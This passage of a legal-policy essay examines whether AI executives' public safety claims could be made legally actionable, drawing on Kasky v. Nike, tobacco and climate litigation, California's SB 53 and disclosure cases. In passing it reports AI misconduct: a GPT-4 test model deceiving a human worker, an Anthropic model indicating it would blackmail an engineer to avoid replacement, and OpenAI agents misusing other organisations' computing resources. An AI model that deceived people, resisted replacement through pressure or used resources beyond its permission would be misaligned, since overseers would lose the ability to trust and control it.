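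Justice Chin, in dissent, objected that this handicapped one side of a debate. The First Amendment fully protected what Nike's critics said about its factories, but Nike could be sued over any factual claim that turned out to be inaccurate. Justice Brown added that Nike's labour practices were themselves the public issue, so Nike could hardly discuss it without describing them. She also thought the test could cover almost everything a company says, because a good reputation helps it sell its products and raises the price of the company itself.

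Brown was right that a motive to promote sales is easy to find in corporate speech. But the majority's test also requires a factual claim about the company's own business, which excludes much of that speech. Kennard answered the point about fairness by saying that Nike knew how its suppliers treated their workers, or could find out. That answer is more convincing for wages than for matters on which the company itself is uncertain, including much of AI safety.

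### The US Supreme Court's dismissal

Nike took the case to the US Supreme Court, which heard argument and received 31 briefs from outside groups, but dismissed the case in June 2003 without deciding it. The separate opinions in *Nike, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Marc Kasky* (2003) show how the justices might have divided.

Justice Stevens, who agreed with the dismissal, thought the Court lacked jurisdiction because the California courts hadn't finished with the case and Kasky had suffered no injury. He also wanted a full factual record before deciding how to treat speech that mixed commercial speech, noncommercial speech and public debate. He wrote that the Court had "broadly (perhaps overbroadly)" denied any constitutional value to false statements of fact, a doubt that anticipated *Alvarez* by nine years.

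Justice Breyer, joined by Justice O'Connor, would have decided the case and thought Nike would probably win. In his view, the political elements of Nike's letter to the universities outweighed the commercial ones, so California needed a stronger justification for regulating it. He was especially troubled that people who had lost nothing could use the courts to fight political opponents. Nike had told the Court that it was withholding its annual corporate responsibility report because of the lawsuit.

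California's voters answered much of Breyer's objection in 2004 by limiting private suits under these laws to people who had lost money or property. The objection doesn't apply when an attorney general sues an AI company. But Stevens thought it was a difficult question whether a company should have less protection against a public prosecutor than against a private plaintiff, and the Court hasn't answered it.

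Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had proposed a narrower ruling. Nike had sent at least one of its statements directly to customers, so the Court could let the suit proceed on that basis and leave the press releases for later. A regulator bringing the first case over an AI executive's interview might likewise pair the interview with a message to customers that makes the same claim.

*Kasky* still binds California's state courts. Courts elsewhere, including the Florida court hearing that state's suit against OpenAI and Altman, don't have to follow it.

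### Classifying what AI executives say

The first element of the *Kasky* test, a commercial speaker, is easy to satisfy because an AI company's chief executive speaks for a business that sells access to its models. The other two elements, audience and content, are harder to satisfy. The following remarks come from an imagined podcast interview.

| Remark | Argument for treating it as commercial | Argument against | Probable result under *Kasky* |
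|---|---|---|---|
| "Outside experts test every model before we release it." | It is a fact about the company's own operations, and customers may care about it | The host asked about regulation, not about the product | Commercial, if the executive spoke partly to promote sales |
| "Our research models can't get out of our test environment." | The company knows how its environment works, and customers may judge a company by how it conducts research | Nobody can buy the research models | Uncertain, though Nike's customers couldn't buy its suppliers' factories either |
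| "Our competitor skips its safety tests." | It may win customers from the competitor | The speaker has no special knowledge of another company's tests | Open, because Kennard declined to decide how to treat claims about competitors |
| "Ten years from now, AI will be under better control than nuclear power." | Public confidence in AI helps the company's sales | It is a prediction about a whole technology | Not commercial |
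| "Congress should let companies set their own danger thresholds." | The policy would save the company money | It is an opinion about legislation | Not commercial |

A state could argue that AI executives are in a better position than Nike to tell the truth. Nike relied partly on subcontractors in other countries, whereas an AI company usually runs its own tests and keeps the results. Business customers may ask about safety before they connect a model to their systems. Executives also give interviews partly to attract customers, so they would have good reason to keep giving them even if the law punished them for inventing test results. It is also harder for listeners to check a claim about an unreleased model than it was for reporters to visit a shoe factory.

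The company could answer that whether anyone can control advanced AI is a major political question, with several bills pending in Congress. Many interviews concern models that don't exist yet. Executives also warn that their own technology could kill people, which advertisers rarely say about their products. Experts disagree about what the warnings and reassurances are worth, and a judge who declared one view "misleading" would be settling a scientific and political argument. The company could also argue, as Brown does about Nike, that an executive can't explain a position on regulation without describing what the company already does.

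The company's argument that its executive's statements are fully protected political speech is strong for predictions and policy opinions, but weak for claims about past events. Whether outside experts examined a model in May is a question of fact, even if legislators would care about the answer. An interview that contains both kinds of statement shouldn't be fully protected throughout, because the executive could have discussed regulation without making up a test.

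The state would still have to prove that the executive was trying to promote sales. In *Kasky*, the judges had to assume Kasky's allegations about Nike's motives were true because the case hadn't reached trial. At trial, a state would need evidence such as a publicity plan that lists the podcast as part of a product launch, or emails from the sales team sending the interview to customers.

### Tobacco companies

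A government can avoid the argument about classification if it can prove fraud, because the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud in any kind of speech. In *United States v. Philip Morris*, the federal government sued the main American cigarette companies in 1999 under the civil part of a law against racketeering. It had to prove that the companies took part in a scheme to get people's money through deception, and that they intended to deceive.

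The cigarette companies also deceived the public outside their advertising. In January 1954, they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to fund research into smoking. An AI executive who says "Safety is our first priority" and pledges a fifth of the company's computing power to safety research makes similar promises. Over the following decades, the cigarette companies used press releases, pamphlets and interviews to deny that science had shown smoking to be harmful or addictive.

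Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in 2006 that the tobacco companies had deceived the public for about fifty years. She compared their public statements with internal documents showing what their scientists and executives knew. A federal appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009. It rejected the companies' free speech defence and held that the protection for lobbying doesn't cover deliberate misrepresentation either. The companies had to publish corrections in newspapers and on television, but further appeals delayed the first of these until November 2017.

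The case is good authority for punishing an executive who knowingly lies to customers in an interview or an open letter, but not one who was merely careless. A similar case against an AI company over catastrophic risk would be difficult, because prosecutors would have to show that the company lied to gain or keep customers or investors. Smokers were paying for a product that was killing them, so the lie was clearly connected to their money. But a false claim that a model can't help terrorists mainly endangers people who may never have bought anything from the company.

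A slogan about priorities may also create more legal risk for a company when it is part of a campaign. The "Frank Statement" would be hard to challenge as a single advertisement about corporate values, but Kessler could read it alongside later denials and internal evidence about the purpose of the companies' research programme.

### Oil companies

Since 2017, dozens of US states, cities and counties have sued oil companies over climate change. Many allege that the companies knew for decades that burning their products would warm the planet and misled the public about it. The companies generally reply that they were taking part in a debate about science and energy policy. These suits are closer to a possible case over AI safety than the tobacco case is, because much of the harm is in the future and falls on people who aren't the companies' customers.

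Their results so far are mixed. In 2019, after a trial, a New York judge rejected the state's claim that ExxonMobil had misled investors about how it accounted for the costs of future climate rules. In 2022 the highest court in Massachusetts let the state's consumer protection suit against ExxonMobil continue. The company had relied on a state law that protects people from lawsuits over their petitions to government, but the court held that the law doesn't apply to enforcement by the attorney general. In January 2025 another New York judge dismissed a consumer suit by New York City. The city had argued that consumers cared about climate change and that the companies had fooled them by not mentioning that fossil fuels cause it. The judge thought these claims couldn't both be true.

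In February 2026 the US Supreme Court agreed to hear a case brought by local governments in Boulder, Colorado, against oil companies. It doesn't appear to have decided the case yet. The companies argue that federal law bars states from imposing liability for the effects of worldwide emissions, so the ruling may have little to do with free speech. But a broad victory for the companies could end many of the other suits. No court appears to have held a trial on whether an oil company's public statements about climate change deceived consumers.

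The judge's reasoning in the New York City case could help AI companies. They might argue, as Altman could in Florida, that general reassurances fooled nobody because warnings about AI were widely reported. That argument wouldn't work for facts only the company knows, such as whether a particular model passed its tests.

### Laws that require companies to publish information

SB 53 also requires developers to publish information about risk, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards courts use to review such requirements. Under *Zauderer*, a Supreme Court case on lawyers' advertising, courts usually uphold a requirement to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product. They may instead apply the stricter *Central Hudson*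 test to commercial speech, and they apply strict scrutiny if the required speech isn't commercial.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled content such as hate speech and misinformation. The court suggested that a state could make companies publish their existing policies, but held that these reports forced them to take positions on politically contested subjects. In another case, the court blocked a requirement that online services report on risks to children, because it would have made companies give opinions about which content was harmful.

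Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging AB 2013, a California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help people compare models, and he applied the *Central Hudson* test. He said that xAI might still win as the case develops.

The company appealed, calling his decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno's *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation, filed a brief in the appeal arguing for a more relaxed standard because accurate information helps people as both consumers and citizens, according to its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, and one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to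 demand information would end. The court hadn't ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), so the law remains in force.

A Ninth Circuit ruling of November 9, 2026 may matter more for safety. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had challenged two California climate disclosure laws (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). The court let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, treating these reports as commercial speech. It blocked the requirement to report suppliers' and customers' emissions. It also blocked required reports on climate-related financial risk, because companies would have to make uncertain predictions and value judgements about a politically contested subject. The ruling was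 preliminary, and both sides can still present their full case to the trial court (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*).

By this reasoning, California could probably make a developer disclose who tested a model and when. A requirement to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk looks more like the climate-risk reports and is more vulnerable to a legal challenge. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts rather than judgements. If a court struck down SB 53's disclosure duties, its ban on false statements might survive, because punishing a company for a false claim it chose to make is different from forcing it to express an opinion. But regulators would then have fewer published facts to prove a claim false.

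California also defended the climate laws as a way to prevent misleading speech, but the court found too little evidence for this. It held that a company doesn't inherently mislead people by lobbying against climate legislation while presenting itself as environmentally responsible. An AI company that promotes its concern for safety while opposing safety bills could make the same defence, so a regulator would need to find a false statement, not just an apparent inconsistency.

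### Speaking to legislators

The First Amendment separately protects the right to petition the government. In *Noerr*, a 1961 case, truck operators sued railroads over a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt trucking. The railroads' publicists had made some of the material look as if it came from independent groups. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law didn't apply to the campaign, even though it deceived people, because its purpose was to influence legislation. Courts have since extended this immunity to many other kinds of civil claims.

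The immunity doesn't cover a "sham", in which someone uses the government process itself to harm a competitor without really seeking the result. In *McDonald v. Smith* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a man could be sued for libel over letters he wrote to the president about a candidate for public office, if he knew his claims were false or recklessly ignored the truth. Together with the tobacco ruling, this suggests that a state could sometimes impose civil liability for a deliberate lie to the government. But courts disagree about how broad the exception for lies is, and the Supreme Court has said that misrepresentation is tolerated more in politics than in court proceedings.

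Lying to Congress can also be a crime, and the immunity is no defence. A witness who lies under oath about something material commits perjury. A separate federal law covers unsworn false statements, including written ones, if the speaker makes them knowingly and wilfully in a congressional investigation or review. Each offence carries up to five years in prison. State perjury laws cover sworn testimony to state legislatures.

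Prosecutors rarely bring such cases, and a witness's careful wording makes them harder to win. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that an answer that is literally true isn't perjury, even if the witness meant it to mislead. In April 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told a House subcommittee under oath that they believed nicotine wasn't addictive. The Justice Department investigated but never charged them with perjury. To convict them, prosecutors would have had to prove that each man didn't believe his own testimony, not just that nicotine is addictive.

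### Statement F: "If a model crossed a danger threshold, we would pause"

The imaginary company's executive makes statement F to a Senate committee that is considering whether a regulator should be able to order a pause. Suppose that a month earlier the executive attended a meeting where the board decided in writing to keep training any model if a competitor was less than six months behind. On the day of the hearing, a competitor was three months behind.

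The statement misrepresents the company's present policy and is not just a promise about future conduct, but consumer law probably still doesn't cover it. The speaker represents a seller and is describing the company's own operations, but is addressing legislators to influence a bill, not customers to sell a subscription. The statement therefore probably wouldn't count as commercial speech under the *Kasky* test, and even if it did, the company could claim immunity for petitioning.

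SB 53 would cover the statement, because pausing is a way to manage catastrophic risk. The company would object that California can't penalise it for what its executive told Congress. The state's best reply would be that the immunity shouldn't apply because the executive knew the statement was false. No court has decided this question under SB 53. If the executive had merely misunderstood the board's policy, the company would have a much stronger defence and probably should win, since legislators need to hear from people who may be mistaken.

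Criminal law is better suited to the lie. If the executive was under oath, the board's written decision would be good evidence of perjury. If not, prosecutors would have to show that the hearing was part of an investigation or review, which is less certain for a hearing on a bill. Either way, "a danger threshold" is vague enough that the executive could claim to have meant a level of danger so extreme that the company would stop regardless of what its competitors were doing.

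If the board had instead adopted a sincere plan to pause and abandoned it a year later, the committee could feel betrayed, but nobody would have committed a crime.

The committee could have made a lie easier to punish by putting the executive under oath and asking a narrower question: "Has your board approved any circumstances in which you would keep training a model after it crossed a threshold in your safety framework?" If the witness had falsely answered "no," it would have been much harder to dispute what the answer meant.

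## The arguments for and against extending the rules to executives

An executive who assures a Senate committee that the company would pause, knowing that the board has decided otherwise, may break no law except a criminal one that prosecutors rarely use. Legislators could extend the truthfulness rules to deal with such cases. The rules would then apply to interviews, posts and testimony as clearly as they do to system cards, and the executive would be liable as well as the company. The case for doing this depends on five premises:

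1. Legislators, workers and the public rely on what executives say about safety.
2. Some of these statements mislead.
3. Existing law leaves a real gap.
4. Liability would make the statements truer, and not merely rarer.
5. Officials can enforce the rule even-handedly.

Someone could agree that executives mislead people and that the law often can't penalize them for it, but still oppose extending the rules to executives because this would silence honest speakers or because officials would use the rules against their opponents.

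### Do people rely on what executives say?

Legislators' staff draw on executives' statements, at least to some extent. In its September 2025 analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited Altman's estimate that AI could be "a few thousand days" from matching people at almost all intellectual work, and noted that Amodei thought it might happen sooner.

Executives have a financial interest in what they say about AI, and sensible listeners allow for that. The committee's staff seem to have done so. They added that some experts doubt such predictions, and they took their outline of the risks from a report by nearly 100 experts from 30 countries.

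Allowing for bias is harder when only the company knows the facts. The staff also described models that had behaved deceptively in tests, and two of their examples came from developers' own system cards. In one, OpenAI's GPT-4 pretended to be a person with poor eyesight so that a human worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website. In the other, an Anthropic model that expected to be replaced indicated that it would blackmail an engineer. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission, so legislators had little to compare these accounts with.

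Workers rely on executives' statements too, since some researchers choose an employer partly because of its promises about safety. There is less evidence that the general public relies on them. The premise that people rely on these statements is strongest for claims about a company's own tests and safeguards, and weakest for forecasts, which people can also get from academics, journalists and competitors.

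### Do some of the statements mislead?

No court appears to have found that an AI executive made a false public statement about safety. There is good evidence that companies don't keep all their commitments, but a broken commitment isn't necessarily a lie. Opponents can fairly object that legislators would create a new kind of liability for a problem that nobody has measured.

However, there would be few proven cases even if lies were common, as long as they were well hidden. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while its agents were already misusing other organisations' computing resources. If the agents had attacked a less watchful target than Hugging Face, the public might still believe the assurance.

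Executives at tobacco companies misled the public about their products for decades, and Cruise's executives left the worst part out of their account of an accident. AI executives have at least as much money at stake, so some of their statements very likely mislead too, which is a reason to extend the rules to them. But nobody knows how common such statements are, which matters when deciding how much honest speech to put at risk to prevent them.

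Executives can also mislead people by exaggerating the danger. A frightening claim can make a model sound powerful, or persuade legislators to pass a law that smaller competitors can't afford to comply with. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, whether they overstate or understate the risk.

### Does existing law leave a gap?

A sceptic could argue that existing law already covers most of the false statements that matter. California can sue a company under the Unfair Competition Law, SB 53 makes no exception for statements on podcasts, investors can sue over lies that affect share prices, and prosecutors can charge witnesses who lie to Congress. If so, the states need more investigators to enforce these laws rather than another statute.

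This argument is fairly strong as applied to companies. If courts read the existing laws as California would like, a chief executive's false claim about testing will usually expose the company to liability under at least one of them.

The argument is weaker for the executives themselves. SB 53 doesn't penalise them, and a state suing them under consumer law must show that they took part in deceiving customers. If only the company is liable, its shareholders pay for a lie that may have helped the chief executive raise money or defeat a bill. Existing law also mainly protects customers and investors, so it may not protect a legislator who drops an amendment after a private assurance.

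The gap is therefore narrower than it first appears, and mostly concerns personal liability, statements to legislators, and statements that matter to people who buy nothing from the company. It would shrink further if California won its suit against OpenAI.

### Would liability make statements truer, or only rarer?

When California enacted SB 53, one objection in online discussions was that the ban on false statements would lead companies to say less, since a company that never mentions catastrophic risk can't make a misleading statement about it. The effect would probably be strongest in interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary. It would also be stronger for unpopular opinions, which officials are more likely to consider misleading. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, some people who contradicted official advice turned out to be right.

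The usual reply is that SB 53's good-faith exception protects honest speakers. Suppose a chief executive says, "Our tests suggest that this model can't help a novice make a weapon, but we've only been testing it for two weeks." If that is an honest and reasonable account of the tests, the company hasn't broken the law even if the model later proves dangerous.

The exception doesn't remove all the risk, though. The company would use it only after an investigation had begun, and would then have to pay lawyers, hand over documents and probably prove that it had been reasonable. Saying nothing in the interview would have cost much less, so even an executive with nothing to hide might follow a lawyer's advice to talk about something else.

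A better reply is that companies can't always stay silent, since SB 53 makes large frontier developers publish summaries of their risk assessments. When a company has to speak, a ban on false statements can make it more truthful without making it say less. In the same online discussions, one defender of SB 53 conceded that the ban might do more harm than good on its own, but thought it worthwhile alongside duties to publish. This reply doesn't help much with interviews, which the extension would add.

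Experience in other fields supports both sides, since liability seems to discourage voluntary statements but make required ones more complete. Companies withhold most forecasts during an initial public offering, and Nike held back a report during Kasky's suit. But Anthropic discusses AI risk frankly in its registration statement, partly because securities law penalises companies for omitting important risks.

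AI executives would be unlikely to stop giving interviews altogether, because they use them to attract customers, staff and political support. Listeners would also lose nothing of value if executives stopped offering reassurances that they couldn't back up.

Silence can even be informative, as the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained in 1981. Suppose the law reliably punishes lies, and three companies have tested their models, with good, middling and poor results. The company with good results publishes them, and people believe it. They now suspect that the two silent companies did worse, so the company with middling results publishes too, to avoid being mistaken for the worst. The company with poor results can stay silent, but everyone can guess that it did badly.

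This works only if people know that a company has results to share and if publishing them does the company little harm. Neither condition reliably holds in AI, because outsiders often don't know which tests a company has run, and frank statements about danger can hurt the company that makes them.

### The suit that quotes companies' own warnings

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to block them from developing advanced models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The plaintiffs rely heavily on what the companies and their executives have said. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they quote:

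- Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, comparing AI development to "summoning the demon";
- Amodei, putting the chance that the future of AI goes very badly at about 25%;
- a Google DeepMind paper warning of harms that could "permanently destroy humanity";
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, acknowledging concerns about keeping humanity in control of superhuman AI.

They also cite Anthropic's investor filing, in which the company warned that a catastrophic AI incident might do more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover.

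The plaintiffs use the executives' warnings to argue that the companies know they can't reliably control what they are building. They don't accuse the executives of lying in those warnings. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," the plaintiffs write. Their claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). They call several practices unlawful, including developing AI that improves itself and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

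The nonprofits may not win. They must show that they lost money or property, though in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test if it diverted staff time to respond to a practice that threatened its mission. They would also have to persuade a judge to stop five companies from doing something that no statute expressly prohibits. No court appears to have ruled on the suit yet.

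State officials also use companies' warnings against them. The California Attorney General points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which supports the state's claim that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable. Florida uses Altman's warnings in a similar way.

Frank warnings carry legal risk even without a new rule for executives, so opponents of the extension can argue that companies already have enough reason to keep quiet. Supporters can answer that the current law favours reassurance, because a warning gives plaintiffs evidence of what the company knew, while a false reassurance in an interview may have no consequences. Both arguments seem right. Liability for false statements would make an honest warning more attractive than a reassuring lie, but it could make silence more attractive than either.

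The rule could also complicate a company's defence. A natural answer to the nonprofits is that the executives' warnings were speculation and the real risk is much smaller. If the law also penalised exaggeration, that answer might expose the executives to a second lawsuit. Amodei could probably defend his 25% figure as a sincere opinion, but a cautious lawyer would advise the next chief executive not to give a number.

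Executives who warn about AI but keep building it risk being sued, and slowing down together can bring a different kind of lawsuit. A separate suit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites CBS News.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outsiders can more easily check an executive's claims if employees feel free to talk. But if false claims carried heavier penalties, a company might restrict what its employees say. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how serious such restrictions could be, although the two sides disagree about what happened.

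OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details.

The researchers deny mishandling information. Korbak wrote that the reason he heard for his firing was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' open letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. They also wrote that communications about the firings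 had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak", as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers might have broken a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and their colleagues might have become more cautious whatever OpenAI intended. Outsiders can't judge the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed.

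Neither side suggests that OpenAI was worried about liability for its executives' statements. The company had other reasons to control information, including trade secrets and security. The case therefore shows that staff can become afraid to speak even without such a rule, but not how much worse the problem would be with one.

One argument against extending the rules to executives is that employees' warnings would be more damaging if an executive's personal liability depended on what people inside the company knew. In its complaint against OpenAI, for example, the California Attorney General quotes current and former employees who warned that rapid progress could soon lead to an irreversible loss of control.

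The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) protects some employees who report to authorities or within their company, but not those who report to outside evaluators such as METR, so it may not help in a dispute like this one. Legislators evidently foresaw the researchers' concern, because the statute requires judges to consider the "chilling effect on other covered employees" when deciding whether to grant temporary relief to an employee who faced retaliation.

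Liability could also give safety staff more influence. If an engineer tells the chief executive in writing that a claim about testing is false, the chief executive risks liability by repeating it. The engineer will send that message only if the law effectively protects them from dismissal. Otherwise, the company may find it easier to discourage such messages than to correct the claim.

### An illustration: lies that pay and warnings that don't

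The figures in this illustration are invented, except for SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million. Suppose a company is considering a false assurance that would help it to win a contract or delay a law. It has a 10% chance of being caught, and if that happens it will pay the maximum. Its expected penalty is:

10% × $1,000,000 = $100,000

If the company cares only about money and faces no other consequences, a false assurance is profitable whenever it is worth more than $100,000. That is very little for a company with revenue of more than $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. If the assurance is worth $5 million, even certain detection wouldn't deter the company, because it would still gain $4 million.

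Real companies have other reasons not to lie. They may face investors' suits, penalties under consumer law, damage to their reputation, and perhaps a separate SB 53 penalty each time they repeat a false claim. But a court might impose much less than the maximum penalty.

A larger penalty would deter more lies, but it could also deter honest warnings. Suppose an executive thinks there is a 30% chance that the company's next model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. A public warning might be worth millions of dollars to society, because it would give hospitals and officials time to prepare, but the company would gain only about $20,000 in goodwill. If there is a 3% chance that a court will wrongly impose a $1 million penalty for a misleading warning, perhaps because the model turned out to be harmless, the expected cost to the company is $30,000. That is more than the company would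 gain, so the executive stays silent.

A company keeps most of the gain from a false assurance but very little of the benefit from a useful warning, which goes mostly to others. Even a small risk of being wrongly held liable can therefore deter a company from giving the warning.

| Maximum penalty | Chance of penalising a false assurance | Chance of wrongly penalising an honest warning | A false assurance pays if the company gains more than | An honest warning pays only if the company gains more than |
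|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | 3% | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| $10 million | 10% | 3% | $1 million | $300,000 |
| $100 million | 10% | 3% | $10 million | $3 million |
| $10 million | 50% | 0.1% | $5 million | $10,000 |

In the table, better evidence does more good than a bigger penalty alone. Raising only the penalty deters lies that are worth more to the company, but it also deters warnings that are worth more. In the last row, investigators also catch more lies and courts make fewer mistakes, so the company would give up a lie worth $4 million and still give the warning worth $20,000.

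The good-faith exception makes a court less likely to penalise an honest warning, but it doesn't cover the cost of defending one. That cost would matter more if executives were personally liable. A fine of $1 million is trivial for OpenAI but very large for most of its managers. Personal liability could therefore deter lies with smaller fines, but it might also make managers more reluctant to give warnings, although neither effect would be strong for a billionaire.

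### Can officials enforce the rule even-handedly?

Most state attorneys general are elected, and AI safety is a political subject. The California Attorney General's Office announced the state's lawsuit against OpenAI in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), a title that seems aimed at voters as much as at lawyers. OpenAI has complained that the state singled it out.

A rule for executives would give officials wide discretion over whom to investigate and for which kind of error. A well-known chief executive may give dozens of interviews a year, and an official who disliked the company could search them all for one careless sentence. An official who thought the dangers of AI were exaggerated could investigate an executive for claiming a 25% chance of disaster, while one who thought they were neglected could do the same over a claim of 1%. The dispute over the FTC's proposal on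 accuracy shows how easily a rule against deception can become a political argument.

Some evidence suggests that enforcement wouldn't simply follow party lines. Florida has a Republican attorney general and California a Democratic one, and both have sued OpenAI over alleged deception. When California served a subpoena on OpenAI in September, the state said it was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with its laws (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The FTC has confirmed that it is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, Bot Mutiny reports. But monitoring an industry is easier than suing all of it, and the best-known state suits over AI safety claims are against OpenAI. That may be because of OpenAI's conduct rather than bias.

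Enforcement could also be uneven for reasons unrelated to politics. A company that publishes a 200-page system card and lets its researchers speak gives investigators thousands of sentences to check, far more than a company that publishes only the legal minimum. If secrecy made a case harder to prove, the rule could fall hardest on the more open companies. Disclosure duties partly solve this problem by setting a minimum for everyone.

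Officials would have less room for bias if the rule covered only factual claims about a company's own conduct, such as whether outside experts tested a model. A hostile official could still choose whose claims to check, as in any area of consumer protection, and an executive would have to pay to fight even a weak case before a judge could dismiss it. The assumption that officials would apply the rule fairly is therefore reasonable for claims about tests and safeguards, but weak for opinions about how dangerous AI will become.

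### Audits, evaluators, disclosure and reputation

If the main difficulty is that outsiders can't check what executives say, legislators could make checking easier instead of punishing speakers.

Through independent audits, which Illinois will require from 2028, an auditor can find out whether a safeguard exists without proving what anyone knew or threatening anyone for speaking. But an annual audit can't quickly correct a false claim in an interview. An auditor also checks the company against a defined standard, such as its safety framework, and an executive may make claims about subjects the framework doesn't mention.

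Outside evaluators who work inside a company can notice problems sooner. METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face attack in late August, about a month after OpenAI disclosed it. The dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow such monitors, and in November the company announced agreements with four outside groups. But if access is voluntary, the company can narrow or end it, and an evaluator who publicly contradicts the chief executive may lose it. Employees also need to know what they may tell evaluators, and the dispute over Korbak's contact with METR may make some of them say less.

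One advantage of required disclosure is that companies can't avoid it by staying silent. However, the Assembly committee's staff noted that SB 53 doesn't set standards for what companies disclose. Developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but they choose how well to do it. Some of the most useful information also goes only to the state, since the statute exempts incident reports and employees' reports from California's public records law. From January 2027, state agencies must publish annual summaries without identifying details. These may show how often things go wrong, but the public won't be able to use them to check a particular chief executive's claim.

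The risk to its reputation can deter a company from lying in any statement or medium, including slogans that no court would consider. A company caught lying may lose staff, customers and influence with legislators, and no official has to decide what is true. But the public must first discover the lie, and people don't always distinguish a lie from a sincere promise that became hard to keep. After Anthropic revised its safety framework, some people decided that all such commitments are worthless. If more people came to think so, an honest company would gain little from its honesty.

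Audits, evaluators and disclosure increase the chance of detecting a lie and reduce the chance of penalising an honest speaker by mistake. In the illustration, these were the changes that deterred lies without silencing warnings. But audits, evaluators and disclosure don't themselves penalise an executive for what he or she says. An auditor who discovered that a chief executive had lied to a legislator could tell the Attorney General, who would still need a law that applied to the lie.

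## Ways to write the rule, tested on the same statements

A legislator writing such a law would have to decide who pays, whose statements count, how much fault the state must prove, whether promises count, who can sue and how large the penalty should be. Small changes in the law's wording can affect whether one of the six test statements breaks it.

### The choices

Making only the company liable is simpler, because the state doesn't have to work out who knew what. Personal liability moves the fine from shareholders to the executive who chose the words, but only if the company can't reimburse the executive or buy insurance against it, so the statute would have to forbid both.

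A rule could cover statements by anyone at the company. That would stop a company from spreading false claims through its staff, but it would also give the company a good reason to check every employee's posts in advance. Limiting the rule to officers and authorised spokespeople avoids giving companies that reason. But a company could still quietly ask an engineer to post something, so the definition of a spokesperson should include anyone who speaks at the company's request.

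The degree of fault matters most for honest mistakes. Statement B is the system card's claim that the required safeguards were in place. Suppose the team that wrote it tested a filter in the chatbot app and assumed it also worked in the service for business customers. If negligence is enough, the company is liable, because a careful company would have tested both. If the state must prove recklessness, the company is liable only if the danger of a mistake was obvious, perhaps because the filter had failed there before. If the state must prove knowledge, the company is liable only if someone knew about the gap. The knowledge standard protects honest speakers most, but it also rewards executives who avoid asking about gaps in the safeguards.

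The *FRONTIER Act*, a federal bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, uses the knowledge standard. A developer may not "knowingly" make an inaccurate statement or convey a false impression in the report it must publish with each new model. The bill's good-faith exception adds little, because someone who knows that a statement is inaccurate can rarely be making it in good faith. The ban doesn't require the error to be material, so it would cover a knowingly false statement about which languages a model supports. But because the ban applies only to the report, it wouldn't cover a deliberate lie on a podcast about whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

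That limit mattered because, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July bill would also have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, and SB 53 was one of its targets. The bill might have replaced California's rule, which covers interviews, with one that doesn't. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that neither the new version nor the two other main frontier AI bills in Congress would override stronger state laws.

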